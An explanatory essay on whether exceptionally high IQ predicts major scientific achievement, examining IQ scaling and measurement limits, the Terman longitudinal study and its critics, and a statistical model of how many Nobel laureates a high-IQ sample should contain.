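# Does exceptionally high IQ predict major scientific achievement?

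## What a very high IQ score measures, and what counts as major achievement

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score on a set of mental tasks such as defining words, completing patterns and holding numbers in memory. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on the others, a finding that the British psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1904 and that IQ tests rely on. Spearman attributed this to a common factor, general intelligence, and most IQ tests still combine several subtests into one overall score meant to represent it.

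Psychologists soon began to ask whether the highest scorers would become the great scientists of their generation. Some chose children with exceptional scores and followed them for decades, as Lewis Terman of Stanford University did with about 1,500 young Californians from the 1920s onward. Others tested scientists who were already famous. Both kinds of study need a measure of ability and a measure of achievement, and both measures are weakest at the extreme high end, the range these studies are about.

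### IQ as a rank

The publisher of a modern IQ test gives it to a sample of people in each age group, ranks their results, and assigns scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About two-thirds of people then score between 85 and 115. An IQ of 130 therefore means that a person did better than about 98 percent of people of the same age. It does not mean the person is 30 percent more intelligent than average, because the scale has no zero point and no unit of intelligence.

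If scores follow a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, each further step up the scale takes in far fewer people than the last.

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | Share of people at or above it | Expected number in a group of 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.33 | 1 in 11 | 365,000 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 91,000 |
| 140 | 2.67 | 1 in 260 | 15,300 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 5,400 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 130 |

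The figures at the bottom of this table, including 1 in 32,000, are extrapolated from the formula for the curve rather than counted. Publishers typically set their scales on a couple of thousand people. In a sample of 2,000, the curve predicts about 45 people above 130, three above 145, and a one-in-sixteen chance of finding anybody above 160. *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites* (Grieder, Bünger and colleagues, 2021) analysed the samples behind three German-language tests. One was an edition of the Stanford-Binet, the oldest American IQ test, and the highest overall score among its 1,829 people was 145.

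### Why older scores run higher

Terman's generation used a different score, the ratio IQ, which is a child's mental age divided by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. Mental age is the age at which the average child performs equally well.

The two scales can give very different scores for the same performance. In *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, a bulletin for the publisher of the modern Stanford-Binet, Ruf (2003) describes Marissa, a girl of about six and a half who scored 136 in quantitative reasoning. Her performance matched that of the average child aged 11 years and 4 months, so the ratio formula would have given her 174. On a normal curve, about 1 person in 120 scores 136 or higher, and fewer than 1 in 2 million score 174 or higher.

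Ratio IQs are hard to compare across ages because a child's mental age does not grow at a steady rate, and a given lead becomes a smaller proportion of age as the child gets older. A five-year-old who performs like an eight-year-old has a ratio IQ of 160, while a fifteen-year-old with the same three-year lead has 120. The formula does not work for adults, since a forty-year-old would need the mind of an average eighty-year-old to reach 200.

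Ruf also reprints a conversion table between the current Stanford-Binet and Form L-M, a 1960 edition that kept a modified ratio score. A 130 on the old form corresponds to 114–121 on the new one, and a 145 corresponds to 122–133. Some of that gap probably comes from outdated norms, because average performance on IQ tests rose during the twentieth century and people score higher when compared with an earlier population. But Ruf attributes most of the gap to the type of score, since it widens as scores rise. The conversion table stops at 145, and the scores of 177 to 200 in Terman's records come from the still older ratio formula, so they have no modern equivalent to look up and cannot go into the rarity table above.

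Staff at the Gifted Development Center in Denver found more than 115 children with scores above 168 over ten years, although a normal curve predicts fewer than six in the whole school population of Colorado. They took this as a sign that highly gifted children are much more common than people realise. But a twentyfold surplus is about what you would expect from reading ratio-type scores as if they were ranks. The real distribution may well also have a somewhat fatter tail than the normal curve.

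### Ceilings and measurement error

Modern scores have the opposite fault. Every test has a ceiling, the highest score it can give, and people above it get the same score. In *More About IQ Scores*, Ruf puts the practical limit of current tests at about 150 and notes that only very young children have generally scored higher. The current Stanford-Binet has an extended scale that in theory runs to 225, but she knew of nobody in the United States whom her colleagues had scored above 160 on it. A long scale doesn't guarantee a high ceiling. Form L-M could give very high scores, but an exceptionally bright ten-year-old could get through its hardest questions.

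Scores below a test's ceiling also vary from one sitting to the next. The usual measure of this is reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how closely scores agree when the same people take the test again. Grieder and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on how a publisher estimates it. When the estimate is based only on how well the parts of the Stanford-Binet agree with each other in a single sitting, reliability is .99, and the 95 percent interval around a person's score is 6 points wide. When people retook the test about three weeks later, reliability was .94 and the interval was 14 points wide. For the longer versions of the other two tests, the retest intervals were 19 to 21 points wide. Someone who scores 130 on one of those could plausibly have a long-run average of 120.

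Measurement error tends to be larger for very high IQ scores. Few questions are hard enough to separate the best performers, so a single slip or lucky guess can move a score by several points. Human scorers also make errors. In *Conditional error variance in the WISC-IV*, graduate students scored made-up answers to vocabulary questions from a widely used children's IQ test, and made more mistakes with very low and very high performers than with average ones.

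How much larger the error becomes is less certain. *CogAT Form 7 Standard Error of Measurement for Standard Age Scores*, from the test's publisher, Riverside Insights, gives a typical error of 3.4 to 4.9 points for the full composite of this common school ability test, depending on grade. That is an average over all pupils. An essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective quotes a handbook on gifted education, according to which the error for very high scores is commonly two to four times the error near the mean. Grieder and colleagues found intervals up to 30 points wide for some groups above 115. Part of that width is probably an artefact of estimating reliability within a narrow band of scores. People inside such a band differ little, so reliability drops even when the error in points stays the same.

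The essayist concludes that scores of 150 and above "simply aren't real". This is close to fair for an ordinary test taken at the usual age, where a 150 and a 160 may differ by one or two questions. But it goes too far as a claim about ability, because a harder test can distinguish between people who get similar scores on an easier one.

Above-level testing gives children a test made for older people. According to Warne (2012), researchers gave the US Army's First World War recruit test to children as young as 11 shortly after the war. Universities have used above-level tests in "talent searches" for about 50 years (*Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools*, 2025). The best-known version gives the SAT, the American college entrance exam, to children of 12 or 13. Before the exam was rescaled in the 1990s, a maths score of 500 by age 13 marked the top 1 in 200, and a score of 700 marked the top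 1 in 10,000, according to Lubinski and Benbow's *Intellectual Precocity*. If these children had waited to take it until 17 or 18, the intended age, nearly all would have bunched at the maximum.

The method has its own limits. Some of the children still reach the maximum score before 13, and an SAT score partly reflects how much mathematics a child has already learned, as well as how well the child reasons. Even so, score differences within the top 1 percent predict doctorates and patents decades later, so they can't be pure noise.

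### What happens to high scores over time

A child with an extreme score has usually had some good luck on the day as well as high ability, and the luck does not carry over to the next test. This is regression to the mean: people whom one selects for an extreme score will, on average, score closer to 100 when they sit another test. If *r* is the correlation between the two tests, and both have the same spread, the expected second score is

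100 + *r* × (first score − 100).

With *r* at .9, a group that scored 145 should average about 140 the next time. With *r* at .4 it should average 118.

The effect appears even when children take the tests at about the same age. In *Identifying Gifted Children*, 13 third-graders who scored 130 or more on one IQ test averaged 136 on that test, but 117 and 108 on two others. The sample is too small to establish the size of the drop, but the formula predicts its direction.

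The correlation between earlier and later scores, *r*, depends heavily on age. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 205 studies that tested the same people more than once, with 87,408 participants in all. For 20-year-olds retested five years later, the average correlation was .76. It was low for preschool children and climbed quickly through childhood. Scores met the usual standard for decisions about individuals, a correlation of .80, only after age seven, and then only over short intervals until adulthood. *A neurocomputational model of developmental trajectories of gifted children* cites earlier British figures consistent with this pattern: scores at 22 months correlated about .2 with scores at age ten, and scores at five years about .4. It also cites a study with a much higher correlation, .72 between ages 4 and 13, so the value depends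 on the tests and the statistical method.

Blanch, Escorial and Colom (2025), in *Developmental Changes in High Cognitive Ability Children*, tracked 1,580 children from a large British twin study who scored above 115 at age seven. Their estimated average fell from 118 at that age to 115 at 12, 112 at 16 and 108 at 21, so they kept less than half of their original lead over the population average. Most of the 207 children who scored above 130 at age seven also had lower scores later. The people in the study who scored above 120 at age 21 had a wide range of childhood scores. The tests differed from age to age, which adds some noise, and the pattern of change varied enormously between individuals.

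A study of what children with very high IQs go on to achieve may really describe adults whose IQs are less exceptional. Hunter College Elementary School in New York admitted pupils as young children, and those in a later follow-up had an average IQ of 157 on Form L-M. The independent writer Gwern, in *Genius Revisited Revisited*, calculates from typical childhood-to-adult correlations that they would have averaged about 133 as adults, which is around the top 1 or 2 percent. Nobody reported their adult scores, so this is an estimate, and it may be too high given how Form L-M compares with modern scales.

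### Measures of achievement

"Major achievement" here means work that specialists rank among the most important in their field. No test measures this, so researchers count accomplishments that committees, patent offices and journals have recognized.

| Measure | Fields covered | Age limit | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize in a science | Physics, chemistry, physiology or medicine | None, but the winner must be alive | At most 9 people a year |
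| Fields Medal | Mathematics | Under 40 at the start of the award year | At most 4 people every four years |
| Turing Award | Computing | None | Usually 1 to 3 people a year |
| At least one patent | Any technology | None | About 1% of people |
| At least one refereed paper in science or technology | Science, technology, engineering, mathematics | None | Under 1% of people |

The last two rows come from Lubinski and Benbow, and the prize rows come from the rules and customs of each award. The prize rows allow a rough estimate of the base rate, meaning how common each outcome is in the whole population. With about 130 million births a year worldwide, nine science Nobel laureates a year would be one person in 14 million. The rate for the Fields Medal is at best one in 130 million, and for the Turing Award it is between one in 40 million and one in 130 million. Rates in rich countries are much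 higher. Gwern puts the American rate for science Nobels at "perhaps 1 per million people", without giving a source. That figure is plausible for a country that has won a large share of them.

Hardly anyone wins a science Nobel for trivial work, but prizes miss many major achievements. No more than three people can share a Nobel, the award often comes decades after the work, and fields such as geology have no Nobel at all. The Fields Medal has an age limit of 40, so it misses mathematicians who do their best work later. Andrew Wiles, for example, completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at 41 and never won one.

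Counting patents and papers has the opposite problem, because it includes minor work. Many patents never earn anything, and a single paper may have dozens of co-authors and few readers. Tenure, a permanent university post, depends on vacancies and on wanting an academic career. Lubinski and Benbow give tenure rates for two groups who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13. Between 4 and 8 percent held tenure at a research-intensive university, which is high for any group of children, but tenure rates miss the achievements of brilliant engineers and surgeons outside academia. Researchers use these weaker measures because a study of a few hundred people will include plenty of patents and quite possibly no laureates.

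### Two different questions

A prospective study tests people first and later checks what they achieved, so it can show what share of high scorers go on to achieve something major. Testing people who have already succeeded, as the psychologist Anne Roe did with eminent American scientists around 1950, is a retrospective study and shows only what scores major achievers have. Writers on genius often confuse these two findings.

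The answers can differ widely, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a country of 10 million people has 100 major achievers, and 40 of them are among the 10,000 "high scorers", the people in the top 1 in 1,000 on an IQ test.

| | Major achievement | No major achievement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 60 | 9,989,940 | 9,990,000 |

High scorers make up only 0.1 percent of the country but 40 percent of the achievers. A high scorer's chance of major achievement is 1 in 250, compared with about 1 in 166,000 for everyone else. The score is therefore very informative, but predicting major achievement for any given high scorer would nearly always be wrong. Even if all 100 achievers were high scorers, 99 percent of high scorers would achieve nothing major, because high scorers outnumber achievers 100 to 1.

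An easier measure of achievement reverses the pattern. Suppose 100,000 people in the same country hold a patent, including 1,000 of the high scorers. Then 10 percent of high scorers count as achievers, but they make up only 1 percent of all achievers.

Measurement error also changes the numbers. Suppose children take the test at age five, and errors in their scores replace half of the true top 10,000 with children who belong just below the cutoff. If those replacements almost never achieve anything major, the high-scoring group will contain about 20 of the 100 achievers instead of 40, and its success rate will fall to 1 in 500, even though ability contributes as much to achievement as before.

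## The Terman study: whom it selected and what they achieved

Lewis Terman began the first large prospective study of high-scoring children in 1921, with a grant from the Commonwealth Fund. In 1916 he had published the Stanford-Binet, his American version of a French intelligence test, and he wanted to learn what very bright children were like and what sort of adults they became. Many educators believed that precocious children were sickly and burned out young, and Terman expected to prove them wrong. He and his successors at Stanford followed the participants into old age.

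### How Terman found the children

Terman could not afford to test every pupil in California, so he relied on teachers to tell him where to look. Terman and Oden (1947), in *The Gifted Child Grows Up*, describe the main search, which ran from September 1921 to July 1922, mostly in large and medium-sized cities:

1. Each teacher in grades three to eight named the brightest, second-brightest and third-brightest children in the class, the youngest child in the class, and the brightest child from the previous year.
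2. The children whom teachers had named in each school sat a group intelligence test.
3. Those with promising scores took a shortened Stanford-Binet, alone with an examiner.
4. Those who did well enough on the short version took the full Stanford-Binet, on which they needed an IQ of 140.

In grades one and two, the teachers' nominees took the Stanford-Binet without a group test first, because the group tests of the time did not work for children that young. The youngest child in a class was slightly more likely to qualify than the child the teacher thought brightest. Teachers tended to judge pupils by what they knew and made little allowance for age.

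The schools in this search had about 160,000 pupils, and the search found 661 children who qualified. Only a small part of the pupils took any test, because each class could supply at most five names and teachers often named the same child two or three times. If classes averaged about 35 pupils, at most one pupil in seven, or about 23,000 children, could have reached even the group test.

Terman added other children by less systematic routes, drawing on schools with about a quarter of a million pupils in all.

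| Route into the study | Number |
|---|---|
| Main search, Stanford-Binet | 661 |
| Other Stanford-Binet cases, some from before 1921 and most of the rest found by volunteer testers | 365 |
| Group tests, nearly all taken by pupils in grades seven to twelve | 444 |
| Brothers and sisters added in 1927–28 | 58 |
| Total (857 boys, 671 girls) | 1,528 |

Some members scored below the IQ cutoff of 140. Terman and Oden write that 62 had IQs between 135 and 139, mostly siblings of other members or older children for whom the test had too few hard questions. But their tables list 65 such children on the Stanford-Binet and another 108 on the group test for high-school pupils, which had a separate admission standard, a score in the top 1 percent.

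The usual figure for the group's average IQ, 151, covers only the 1,070 children who took the Stanford-Binet. The 428 high-school pupils for whom Terman and Oden tabulate group-test scores averaged 142.6, so the average for the whole sample was closer to 149. Terman thought the older pupils were just as able and attributed their lower average to their test's low ceiling. All these are old-style scores, which run higher than modern ones.

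### The children whom the search missed

Terman's assistants checked the teachers' nominations by testing every pupil in three schools afterward. The nominations had included close to 90 percent of the children who qualified. Terman and Oden suspected that the qualifying children the teachers missed did less well in their schoolwork or spoke up less in class.

Keating (1975), in *Possible Sampling Bias in Genetic Studies of Genius*, thought the losses were heavier. He calculated that a normal curve with a standard deviation of 16 points predicts 1,042 children above 140 among the 168,000 pupils reported in Terman's first volume, whereas Terman had found 649. Keating's second estimate, from the percentages in Terman's test manual, was 840. By these figures, the search missed between 24 and 40 percent of the eligible children. Keating also noticed that the group's average was about 6 points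 higher than the curve predicts for people above 140, which suggests that most of the missing children would have scored between 140 and 150.

This calculation depends heavily on the spread of scores on the 1916 test, which nobody had established. Keating shows that with a standard deviation of 13.5, the curve predicts only 267 children, far fewer than Terman found. With the modern value of 15, it predicts about 640, almost exactly the number he found. The surplus of very high scores may be due as much to the old scoring formula as to teachers overlooking borderline children. Keating did not think his result overturned the study's main conclusions, and urged caution only where the gap between Terman's group and the general population was small.

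Terman's search covered very few rural schools. It also left out the schools that only Chinese and Japanese children attended, an omission Terman and Oden later regretted.

### What became of the high scores

In 1940 most of the members took the Concept Mastery test, a half-hour test of vocabulary and verbal reasoning. Terman's colleague Quinn McNemar estimated from several rough comparisons that they stood about 2.1 standard deviations above the adult average. That corresponds to an IQ of about 134, a level that roughly 1 person in 56 reaches.

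Terman thought close to half of the apparent drop came from measurement error and the difference between the two tests, and he distrusted the norms behind the estimate. Still, regression to the mean would produce a drop of about this size if childhood and adult scores correlate at .66. The children Terman selected scored in the top 0.5 percent, but as adults they averaged around the top 2 percent.

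### Degrees, jobs and income

The members reached adulthood during the Depression, and by 1945, when their average age was about 35, many of the men had spent three or four years in military service or war work. Even so, the group had done far better than the general population on every ordinary measure of success.

| Measure | Terman group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated from college, by 1945 | 69% of men, 67% of women | About 8% of white Californians |
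| Held a PhD or equivalent, by 1945 | About 5% | 1 or 2 in 1,000 |
| Men in the two highest occupational classes, 1940s | About 80% | About 14% of employed Californians |
| Men earning $5,000 or more, 1944 | 45% | 7% of employed men in the United States |
| Median income of white-collar men, 1954 | $10,556 | About $5,800 |

The last row comes from Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000), and the others from Terman and Oden.

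Time magazine reported that when the men in Terman's study were about 30, half had entered professions, most often law, and the men had together taken out more than 80 patents. Others were playing in jazz bands, dealing in rare stamps or farming foxes. By the end of 1945 the whole group had published about 90 books and 1,500 articles, more than half of the articles scientific, and held more than 100 patents. Two men, a radio engineer and a chemist, held nearly half of the patents, and Terman and Oden knew of no patent among them all that was of "epoch-making importance".

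Members of the group continued to earn degrees after the war. Albert Hastorf, the Stanford psychologist who directed the project from 1989, counted 97 PhDs, 57 medical degrees and 92 lawyers. Oden (1968) reported that the study had lost contact with only 26 members by the 1960 follow-up, so these successes are not limited to members who chose to reply.

Terman and Oden also compared their men with the 348 Rhodes scholars whom the United States sent to Oxford between 1927 and 1937, who in 1945 were about the same age as Terman's men. Of the scholars whose occupations were on record, 79 percent worked in professions, against 48 percent of the Terman men. The figure for the 150 most successful Terman men was 69 percent, but Terman and Oden had picked those 150 for their success. Selection at 22, based on college work and signs of leadership, identified future professionals better than an IQ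 score at 11, though the Rhodes scholars had already finished college, which 30 percent of the Terman men never did.

Few members of the study reached the highest levels of achievement. Terman and Oden judged in 1947 that 20 or 25 had won or would probably win a national reputation as scientists, and doubted that 1,500 people picked at random would produce a tenth as many. Of the 150 most successful men, seven had an entry in *Who's Who* and one belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, to which leading American scientists elect one another. Terman and Oden do not name him, but they describe a professor who ran a large wartime laboratory working against enemy radar. The description fits Frederick Terman, a Stanford engineer whose father, Lewis Terman, had enrolled him in the study.

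### The best-known members

Terman promised his subjects anonymity, and Stanford Magazine counted only about 30 whose names had become public. Any list of notable members is therefore incomplete. The scientists on it include:

- Ancel Keys, a physiologist who became famous for linking cholesterol to heart disease. During the war he helped to run a long experiment on the effects of semi-starvation.
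- Norris Bradbury, a physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory.
- Lee Cronbach, a psychologist whose name is attached to the most widely used statistic for the reliability of tests.
- Robert Sears, a psychologist at Stanford who later took over the study of which he was himself a subject.

Outside science, Edward Dmytryk directed *The Caine Mutiny*, Jess Oppenheimer worked in Hollywood, and Shelley Smith Mydans reported for *Life*.

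According to Hastorf, no member won a Nobel Prize or a Pulitzer Prize. These prizes are so rare that their absence among 1,528 people is weak evidence by itself. Terman and Oden had already written that nobody in the group showed promise of matching Newton or Darwin, but that nobody in the whole American population since the Jamestown settlement had matched them either. The group did include Keys and Bradbury, who were major figures by most standards, and a random sample of this size from California schools would have been very lucky to contain either.

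### Members who scored above 170 and 180

If each additional IQ point raised the odds of achievement, the members at the top of Terman's list should have achieved more than the rest. Terman and Oden compared the men who had scored 170 or more with all the men in the study. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton writes in Nautilus that 77 members had IQs between 177 and 200. This looks like a mistake, since Terman and Oden's table has 77 children at 170 or above and only 45 at 175 or above.

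| Men in the study | IQ 170 or above | All |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated from college | 85% | 70% |
| College grades averaging A | 30% | 12% |
| College grades averaging below B | 28% | 27% |
| In a profession, 1940 | 62% | 45% |
| Average monthly earnings, 1940 | $245 | $247 |

The high scorers did better in college and entered professions more often. They earned about the same as the group as a whole but were about two and a half years younger, so the comparison probably understates how well they were doing. Terman and Oden were puzzled that more than a quarter of the high scorers had college records they called only fair to poor. The high scorers' fathers had more often been professionals (56 percent, against 33 percent), so family background may account for some of their lead. The women who had scored 170 or above did not differ from the other women in occupational status. Terman and Oden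 concluded that no line on the IQ scale separates potential genius from relative mediocrity, and noted that some of their most accomplished subjects had tested no higher than the group's average.

In 1984 the psychologist David Feldman compared the 26 members who had scored 180 or more with 26 others he drew at random from the study. The World Database of Happiness entry *Feldman (1984): study US California 1921* describes this design and reports that a quarter of the people had dropped out by the last round of questions. Feldman concluded that the extra IQ points made little difference and that so high a score does not indicate genius in the usual sense of the word.

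His result rules out the popular idea that a child with an IQ of 180 is a future Einstein, but his sample was too small to rule out a real advantage. With 26 people in each group, a threefold difference in the odds of an outcome that occurs in one person in a hundred would usually go undetected. The two groups were probably also closer together as adults than their childhood scores suggest. The high-IQ group had averaged about 185, some 35 points above the rest, and at McNemar's correlation of .66 that gap would shrink to about 23.

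### Shockley and Alvarez

Two boys whom Terman's project tested and rejected later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. William Shockley shared the 1956 prize for the transistor. Luis Alvarez won in 1968, largely for his work on hydrogen bubble chambers, which make the tracks of subatomic particles visible. Writers on intelligence have retold the story ever since, usually to argue that IQ tests miss genius.

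Stanford Magazine and Simonton both report the rejections, but neither gives a score. Other accounts disagree about the margin. Some say the boys fell a few points short, and one puts the gap at about 11 points. Both versions could be right, because the official cutoff was 140 but Terman made exceptions for scores as low as 135. A boy who scored 129 would have missed the first cutoff by 11 points and the second by 6. Without the original test records, one can say only that both boys probably scored in the 120s or 130s.

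It is also unclear how Shockley came to take the test. He grew up in Palo Alto, outside the areas that Stanford Magazine says the main search covered (Los Angeles, San Francisco and the East Bay), so he may have come in through one of the less systematic routes.

A low score would not be very surprising for a child like Shockley, who was 11 or 12 during the main search. Terman and Oden admit that the 1916 Stanford-Binet had too few hard questions for older children and gave some of them scores that were too low. Measurement error alone could explain a shortfall of a few points and, less plausibly, one of 11 points. The test also relied heavily on language, which may not have been a future experimental physicist's greatest strength.

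Simonton concluded that Shockley and Alvarez could have skipped the test and still surpassed every child who passed it. That is true, but it is weaker evidence against IQ scores than it seems. On a modern scale, about five times as many people score between 130 and 140 as above 140, so the lower band can produce more laureates even if each person in it has a smaller chance. Terman and Oden called the cutoff "purely arbitrary" and said they had not meant it to identify potential geniuses. The rejections do show that a cutoff of 140 on one childhood test can exclude future great scientists.

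### Terman's help to his subjects

Terman grew attached to the people he was studying and intervened in their lives. "It's what you'd expect a mentor to do, but it's bad science," Hastorf told Stanford Magazine. Terman wrote recommendation letters that mentioned their place in the study, and he helped several of them get into Stanford and other universities. In 1923 the Los Angeles authorities were considering whether to return the 14-year-old Dmytryk, a runaway, to a father who beat him, and a letter from Terman helped to send him to a good foster home. Early in the Second World War Terman vouched for a Japanese-American family in the study who feared internment, and the family remained free.

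Nobody knows how many members Terman helped, since he often acted without telling them. A quarter of the men and almost a third of the women said that being in the study had itself changed their lives. Some drew confidence from it, while others complained of the pressure to succeed or thought that being labeled gifted had made them complacent.

But Stanford Magazine points out that many who did well had received nothing from Terman beyond an occasional pat on the back. His help would mostly have raised the rate of college degrees and good first jobs, so the gap between the Terman group and everyone else on those measures is probably somewhat too large. His help gives no reason to think that the study undercounts major scientists.

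### Terman's eugenics

Terman belonged to the leading American eugenics societies and argued for the forced sterilization of people he and others called feebleminded. Under state laws that allowed this, doctors sterilized more than 60,000 people in mental institutions, most of them against their will. Terman also welcomed the 1924 immigration quotas. He drew back from his harshest views in the 1930s and told friends he regretted some of what he had written about "inferior races", but he never said so in public.

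Terman's conviction that intelligence was inborn influenced how he interpreted the results, but it is less likely to have affected a count of doctorates. By 1947 he and Oden were writing that heredity and environment must both contribute to the success of children from professional families, and that they could not say how much each contributed.

Warne (2018), in *An Evaluation (and Vindication?) of Lewis Terman*, examines the common criticisms that Terman overrated IQ, trusted too much in meritocracy and leaned too far towards genetic explanations. Warne finds some truth in each, and adds that Terman readily formed strong opinions from weak data, a fault that critics have tended to overlook. But he also credits Terman with changing his mind when new evidence came in, and notes that Terman warned readers about the limits of IQ scores as early as 1916. *Gifts That Keep on Giving*, a recent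 summary by the Templeton Foundation, is also mixed. It lists Terman's support for eugenics, the narrow sample and his recommendation letters for participants, but still treats the records as a valuable resource.

### Would children from similar families have done as well?

Terman's group was overwhelmingly white, urban and middle class. According to Stanford Magazine, the 1,528 included two African-Americans, six Japanese-Americans and one American Indian. In the main search group, 31 percent of the fathers were professionals and another 50 percent worked in business or semi-professional jobs. Parents averaged four or five more years of schooling than other Americans of their generation, a third of the fathers had finished college, and the average home contained 328 books.

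In the 1950s the Harvard sociologist Pitirim Sorokin argued that these advantages were enough to explain the results, and that a random group of children from similar families would have done just as well. Terman had no such group for comparison. He had compared his subjects with unselected schoolmates in childhood and, in adulthood, with the general population, which was much poorer and less educated.

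A comparison in Terman and Oden's book suggests that Sorokin's claim is too strong for doctorates. A federal survey had followed nearly 50,000 people who graduated from 31 American universities between 1928 and 1935. Like Terman's group, college graduates of that period came disproportionately from comfortable homes. Among the men in the survey, 1.5 percent had taken a PhD, compared with 8.4 percent of the male college graduates in Terman's group by 1940. Terman's graduates had had a few more years to finish, but that is unlikely to account for a more than fivefold difference. Sorokin's claim is more plausible for finishing college or earning a good salary, where a family's money and connections count for more.

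A better test would have compared the members with their own brothers and sisters, who grew up in the same homes. Terman and Oden listed this among the things they would have done with unlimited funds: they would have tested every sibling and followed the careers of the low scorers as closely as those of the children who had qualified.

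## How many laureates a high-IQ sample should contain

No member of Terman's group won a Nobel Prize, but two boys he turned away did. Critics of IQ tests, including Simonton in Nautilus, have counted this against the tests, but laureates are so rare that even a perfect test might have found none among 1,528 children. How likely that is depends on the base rate of the prize and on how steeply the chance of winning rises with IQ.

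### An illustrative model

Nobody has measured how the chance of a Nobel Prize rises with IQ, so the model here is an illustration. Let *z* be a person's IQ in standard deviations above the mean, so that an IQ of 130 is *z* = 2 and an IQ of 145 is *z* = 3. Suppose that every extra IQ point multiplies the chance of a prize by the same factor. Then

chance of a prize at *z* = A × exp(*bz*),

where *b* sets the steepness of the rise and A is a constant that makes the total match the base rate. The share of the population at each *z* is proportional to exp(−*z*²/2), which is the normal curve. The share of laureates at each *z* is therefore proportional to the product of the two:

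exp(*bz*) × exp(−*z*²/2) = exp(*b*²/2) × exp(−(*z* − *b*)²/2).

The first factor on the right does not depend on *z*. The second is a normal curve with the same spread as the general population's, but centred on *z* = *b*. Laureates' average IQ is therefore 130 if *b* is 2, 145 if *b* is 3 and 160 if *b* is 4. A guess about that average determines *b*, and the constant A then equals the base rate times exp(−*b*²/2).

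These three values of *b* mean that each additional IQ point raises the chance of a prize by 14, 22 or 31 percent. With a base rate of one science laureate per million people, individual chances are as follows.

| IQ | If laureates average 130 | If laureates average 145 | If laureates average 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 3 billion |
| 130 | 1 in 135,000 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 1 million |
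| 145 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 160 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 550 | 1 in 340 |

In the version where the chance of winning rises most steeply with IQ, someone with an IQ of 160 is about nine million times as likely to win as someone of average IQ, but still has a 99.7 percent chance of never winning.

The model has obvious faults. It has no threshold above which extra IQ stops helping, and it lets the chance of becoming a laureate grow without limit. With *b* at 4, that chance passes 100 percent at an IQ of about 182. The model also averages over everything else that matters, from interests to luck. The faults at the extreme top have little effect on a calculation about children selected at 140, because very few of them have IQs near 182.

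### Expected laureates among Terman's children

A rough check supports Gwern's base rate of one science laureate per million Americans. If Americans win about half of the nine science prizes available each year, and about four million Americans are born each year, the rate is close to one per million.

About 1 person in 260 has an IQ of 140 or more. If laureates average 145, the model puts 63 percent of them above 140. A random person above 140 is then about 165 times as likely to win as a random member of the population (0.63 × 260). Among 1,528 such people, the expected number of laureates is 0.25, and the chance of finding none is exp(−0.25), or 78 percent.

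| Laureates' average IQ | Share of laureates above 140 | Expected among 1,528 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 25% | 0.10 | 90% |
| 145 | 63% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 160 | 91% | 0.36 | 70% |

No assumption about IQ can raise the expected number of laureates much further. If every laureate in history had an IQ above 140, people above that line would be 260 times as likely to win as the average person, and a group of 1,528 of them would be expected to include 0.4 laureates. If laureates average 145, Terman would have needed about 18,000 children to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

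These figures assume a perfect test of adult ability, which Terman did not have. If the childhood score correlates at *r* with adult IQ, the chance of a prize rises with the childhood score as exp(*rbz*), more slowly than with adult IQ. With *r* at 0.7, slightly above the .66 that McNemar's estimate for Terman's group implies, the expected numbers of laureates fall to 0.04, 0.11 and 0.22, and the chance of no laureate rises to 96, 89 and 80 percent.

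Terman's own search suggests a much higher base rate, which considerably raises the number of laureates to expect in a high-IQ sample. In *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) estimate that there were two future laureates among 168,000 candidates, or about 12 per million.

| Laureates' average IQ | Expected among 1,528, perfect test | Chance of none | Expected, childhood test with *r* = 0.7 | Chance of none |
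|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1.2 | 30% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 145 | 3.0 | 5% | 1.4 | 26% |
| 160 | 4.3 | 1% | 2.6 | 7% |

At a rate of 12 laureates per million, the absence of laureates would be fairly strong evidence against a steep link between IQ and prizes, at least if the test was accurate. But that rate is almost certainly too high, because people know about this pool of children only because two of them became famous. If the true rate were one per million, a pool of 168,000 would contain two or more laureates about one time in 80. American elementary schools had roughly 20 million pupils in the early 1920s, enough for more than a hundred pools of that size, so one or two such clusters would be expected by chance alone.

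Terman's children had advantages over the average American child, including comfortable homes and, for many, two strong universities nearby. Their base rate of laureates was probably above one per million, perhaps two or three times that. If it was three per million, the childhood test had an *r* of 0.7, and laureates averaged an IQ of 145, the expected number of laureates is 0.34, and the group would contain none 71 percent of the time.

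### The two rejected boys

Shockley and Alvarez, both future laureates, took Terman's test. The narrower question is how often a cutoff of 140 would exclude both. The base rate of laureates no longer matters because we already know that two were tested.

If laureates average an IQ of 145, then under the model 37 percent of them would score below 140 on a perfect test. The probability that two given laureates would both be missed is 0.37 × 0.37, or 0.14. An imperfect childhood test would miss more, because future laureates' scores also regress to the mean. If they average 145 as adults and the correlation between childhood and adult scores is 0.7, they averaged only about 132 as children.

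| Laureates' average adult IQ | Average childhood score, *r* = 0.7 | Perfect test misses both | Childhood test misses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (IQ makes no difference) | 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 130 | 121 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 145 | 132 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 160 | 142 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

With a realistic childhood test, the chance that both boys would fail is about one half if laureates average an IQ of 145, and one in five if they average 160. Their failure is therefore evidence against the highest averages. Someone who began by thinking averages of 130, 145 and 160 equally likely should, after learning that both boys failed, give them probabilities of about 53, 34 and 13 percent. Both boys failing is also about twice as likely if IQ makes no difference as it is if laureates average 145, but that is slight evidence for a claim that so much other data contradicts.

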